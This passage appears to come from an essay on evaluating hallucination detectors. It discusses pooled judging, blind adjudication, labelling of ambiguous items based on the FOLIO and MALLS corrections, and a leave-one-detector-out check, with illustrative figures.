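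The size of the ranking errors depended on the measure. In a comparison with about 300 judgments per topic, the greedy method moved one run down 11 places on precision in the top ten, while a random sample weighted by rank moved no run by more than one place. On MAP, the largest drop was two places with the greedy method and seven with the random sample.

For detectors, a rule like this would direct reviewers to the flags of the most precise new detector and leave the others with many unjudged flags, which would then count against them. If reviewers can't judge every flag, it is fairer to have them judge a random sample from each detector. A fixed batch is also easier to manage. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, a 2022 study of how to order pooled documents, notes that with a fixed pool, assessors can correct earlier judgments in any order, and organisers can predict the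 workload and divide a topic between people.

Cormack and colleagues also proposed interactive searching and judging, in which assessors run their own searches and change the query as they learn what relevant documents look like. A reviewer who has confirmed a false calorie figure could likewise search the other chatbot responses for calorie figures. This can uncover errors that no detector flagged, and so lower every detector's inflated recall. But it mostly finds errors of a kind already known, and Buckley and colleagues warn that the judgments may favour systems similar to the search tool the assessors used.

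### Hiding the source of a flag

Adjudicators who know that a flag came from the new detector may judge it too leniently or too harshly. When Voorhees and colleagues had TREC-8 judged again, the assessors didn't know which system had retrieved which document. Voorhees also describes how TREC pools list documents in order of identification number, so that an assessor can't infer how highly a system ranked them.

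Hiding which detector produced a finding is harder when the detector also writes comments, because a reviewer may recognise a model's style. Putting all comments into one format would help. Withholding them until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict would also help, since comments can sway reviewers.

Even so, reviewers soon notice if most of the flags they see are real errors, as about 71% of B's unjudged flags are. If they come to expect this and wrongly accept ten of the 20 false alarms, B's precision rises from 0.83 to 0.90 and its F1 from 0.77 to 0.81. A's F1 drops from 0.69 to 0.67 because those ten false alarms now count as errors it missed.

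Mixing in 68 random unflagged items would lower the share of errors in the batch from 71% to about 37%. It would double the work, but the same judgments also help estimate how many errors remain unflagged. Unflagged items would still stand out if only the flagged ones came with comments, so a language model could write an objection to each unflagged item as well. Comparing how often reviewers mark these items as errors with and without the objections would show how easily a comment persuades them.

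The case for mixing in ordinary sections is largely an inference. Cecil and Freedman adjudicated only sections with some sign of an error, and they acknowledge that they don't know how well adjudicators would agree on a random sample. Their experts judged most of these sections to be wrong, but without ordinary sections for comparison, it is hard to know how much seeing only suspect sections contributed to those verdicts.

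The batch should also include some items that already have settled verdicts, to check whether the reviewers' standard has changed since the previous version. When Buckley and colleagues had a new assessor look for missing relevant documents in a web collection, the assessor also rejudged five previously judged documents per topic, and agreement with the original verdicts was within the expected range. For TREC-8, the new assessors read the earlier judgments on a topic before making their own.

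### Ambiguous items and the correction of FOLIO and MALLS

Some flags have no clear answer, and forcing reviewers to choose between "error" and "correct" hides that. A correction of two logic datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, avoided this forced choice. The datasets pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every student passed an exam". A model gets credit if its formula is logically equivalent to the reference, so a wrong reference penalises a right answer, just as a missing error label penalises a detector that correctly flags the error.

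For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers trained in logic check 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries. Each reviewed half and then checked the other's half. The reviewers found a wrong formula in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. Before discussion, they had disagreed about correctness on 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries, and about ambiguity on 10.2% and 13%.

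They called a sentence ambiguous if it allowed several defensible formulas that weren't equivalent. In FOLIO, 17.8% of entries were ambiguous, and in MALLS, 51% were. These entries stayed in the datasets with a label, so models can be scored with and without them. On the corrected FOLIO, Gemma 4 scored 74.2% on all entries and 82.7% without the ambiguous ones. On MALLS, excluding them raised Gemma 4's score but slightly lowered those of the other two models.

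A hallucination reference could report precision twice, once with ambiguous flags counted as right and once with them counted as wrong. Deleting the ambiguous flags would be less fair, because reviewers discover ambiguity mainly in the items that detectors flag. Deletion would remove one detector's debatable flags, while equally debatable text that nobody flagged would keep the label "correct".

The corrections raised three models' scores by 11 to 23 percentage points on FOLIO and 16 to 20 on MALLS. Fixing wrong formulas may not account for the whole gain, because the models also received a corrected list of symbols to use. On FOLIO, the order of the models stayed the same, but Gemma's lead over the second model grew from 2.5 points to 12.7. The reviewers never saw the tested models' outputs, so they couldn't have fitted the corrections to any model's way of reasoning. Incremental judging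 can't fully rule out such fitting, because the detectors' findings determine what reviewers read.

Brunello and colleagues also tested whether a language model could direct reviewers to the entries most likely to be wrong. The model labels each formula "yes", "no" or "?", and proposes a replacement when it judges the formula inadequate. Reviewers start with malformed outputs and "?" entries, then check "no" entries, and finally "yes" entries. In a simulation with an error-free reviewer, checking 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS in this order brought that dataset to 90% accuracy. Checking the same share in random order brought either dataset to about 76%.

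Much of that gain comes from replacements that nobody reviewed. FOLIO starts with 57.5% of its formulas correct, so fixing 20% of the entries could bring it to 77.5% at most, and MALLS could reach only 63%. The rest of the gain must come from the model's rewrites, which could favour similar models in a later comparison. The published corrections avoid this because people checked every entry. A model could still set the order of review for a hallucination reference, provided that reviewers read its proposed labels before adding them and also sample the items it accepted.

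### A leave-one-detector-out check

Before scoring a new detector without new judging, an evaluator can check how each existing detector would have scored if the items that only it flagged had not been judged. This is the leave-out-uniques test applied to flags, and it requires a record of which detectors flagged each item.

1. Choose a detector, together with any others that share its model or are otherwise close variants.
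2. Find the confirmed errors that only this group flagged, and change their labels back to "correct".
3. Rescore every detector.
4. Record how much the group's scores fall and how many places it drops.

To run the check on version 2 of the hypothetical reference, suppose B found 60% of the errors that only A contributed to version 1, just as it found 60% of all errors. A then has 32 unique finds and B has 48.

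| Left out | Labelled errors | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| A | 136 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| B | 120 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Each detector loses roughly a quarter of its F1 when left out, and B falls behind A. Because these losses are so large, evaluators should adjudicate the next detector's flags before ranking it.

The figures probably exaggerate how much a third detector's score would suffer, because removing one of two detectors leaves a much less complete reference than the one a third detector would be scored against. If a detector C were as good as B and the errors it found were spread evenly over all 200, it would score 0.65 on version 2 and 0.73 after adjudication, a loss of 11%.

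As with search systems, a small loss is reassuring only if the detectors differ enough. If all nine new GPT-5 runs joined the medical reference, leaving out any one of them would change little, since the other eight would have flagged most of the same sections. Leaving out all the GPT-5 runs together, as Nelson and colleagues did with their model families, is more informative.

The check also leaves some of a detector's influence in place. In Cecil and Freedman's dataset, the sections on which annotators disagreed would have gone to adjudicators even without the original judge, so the check keeps those sections' labels. But the judge's comments may have influenced the adjudicators' verdicts.
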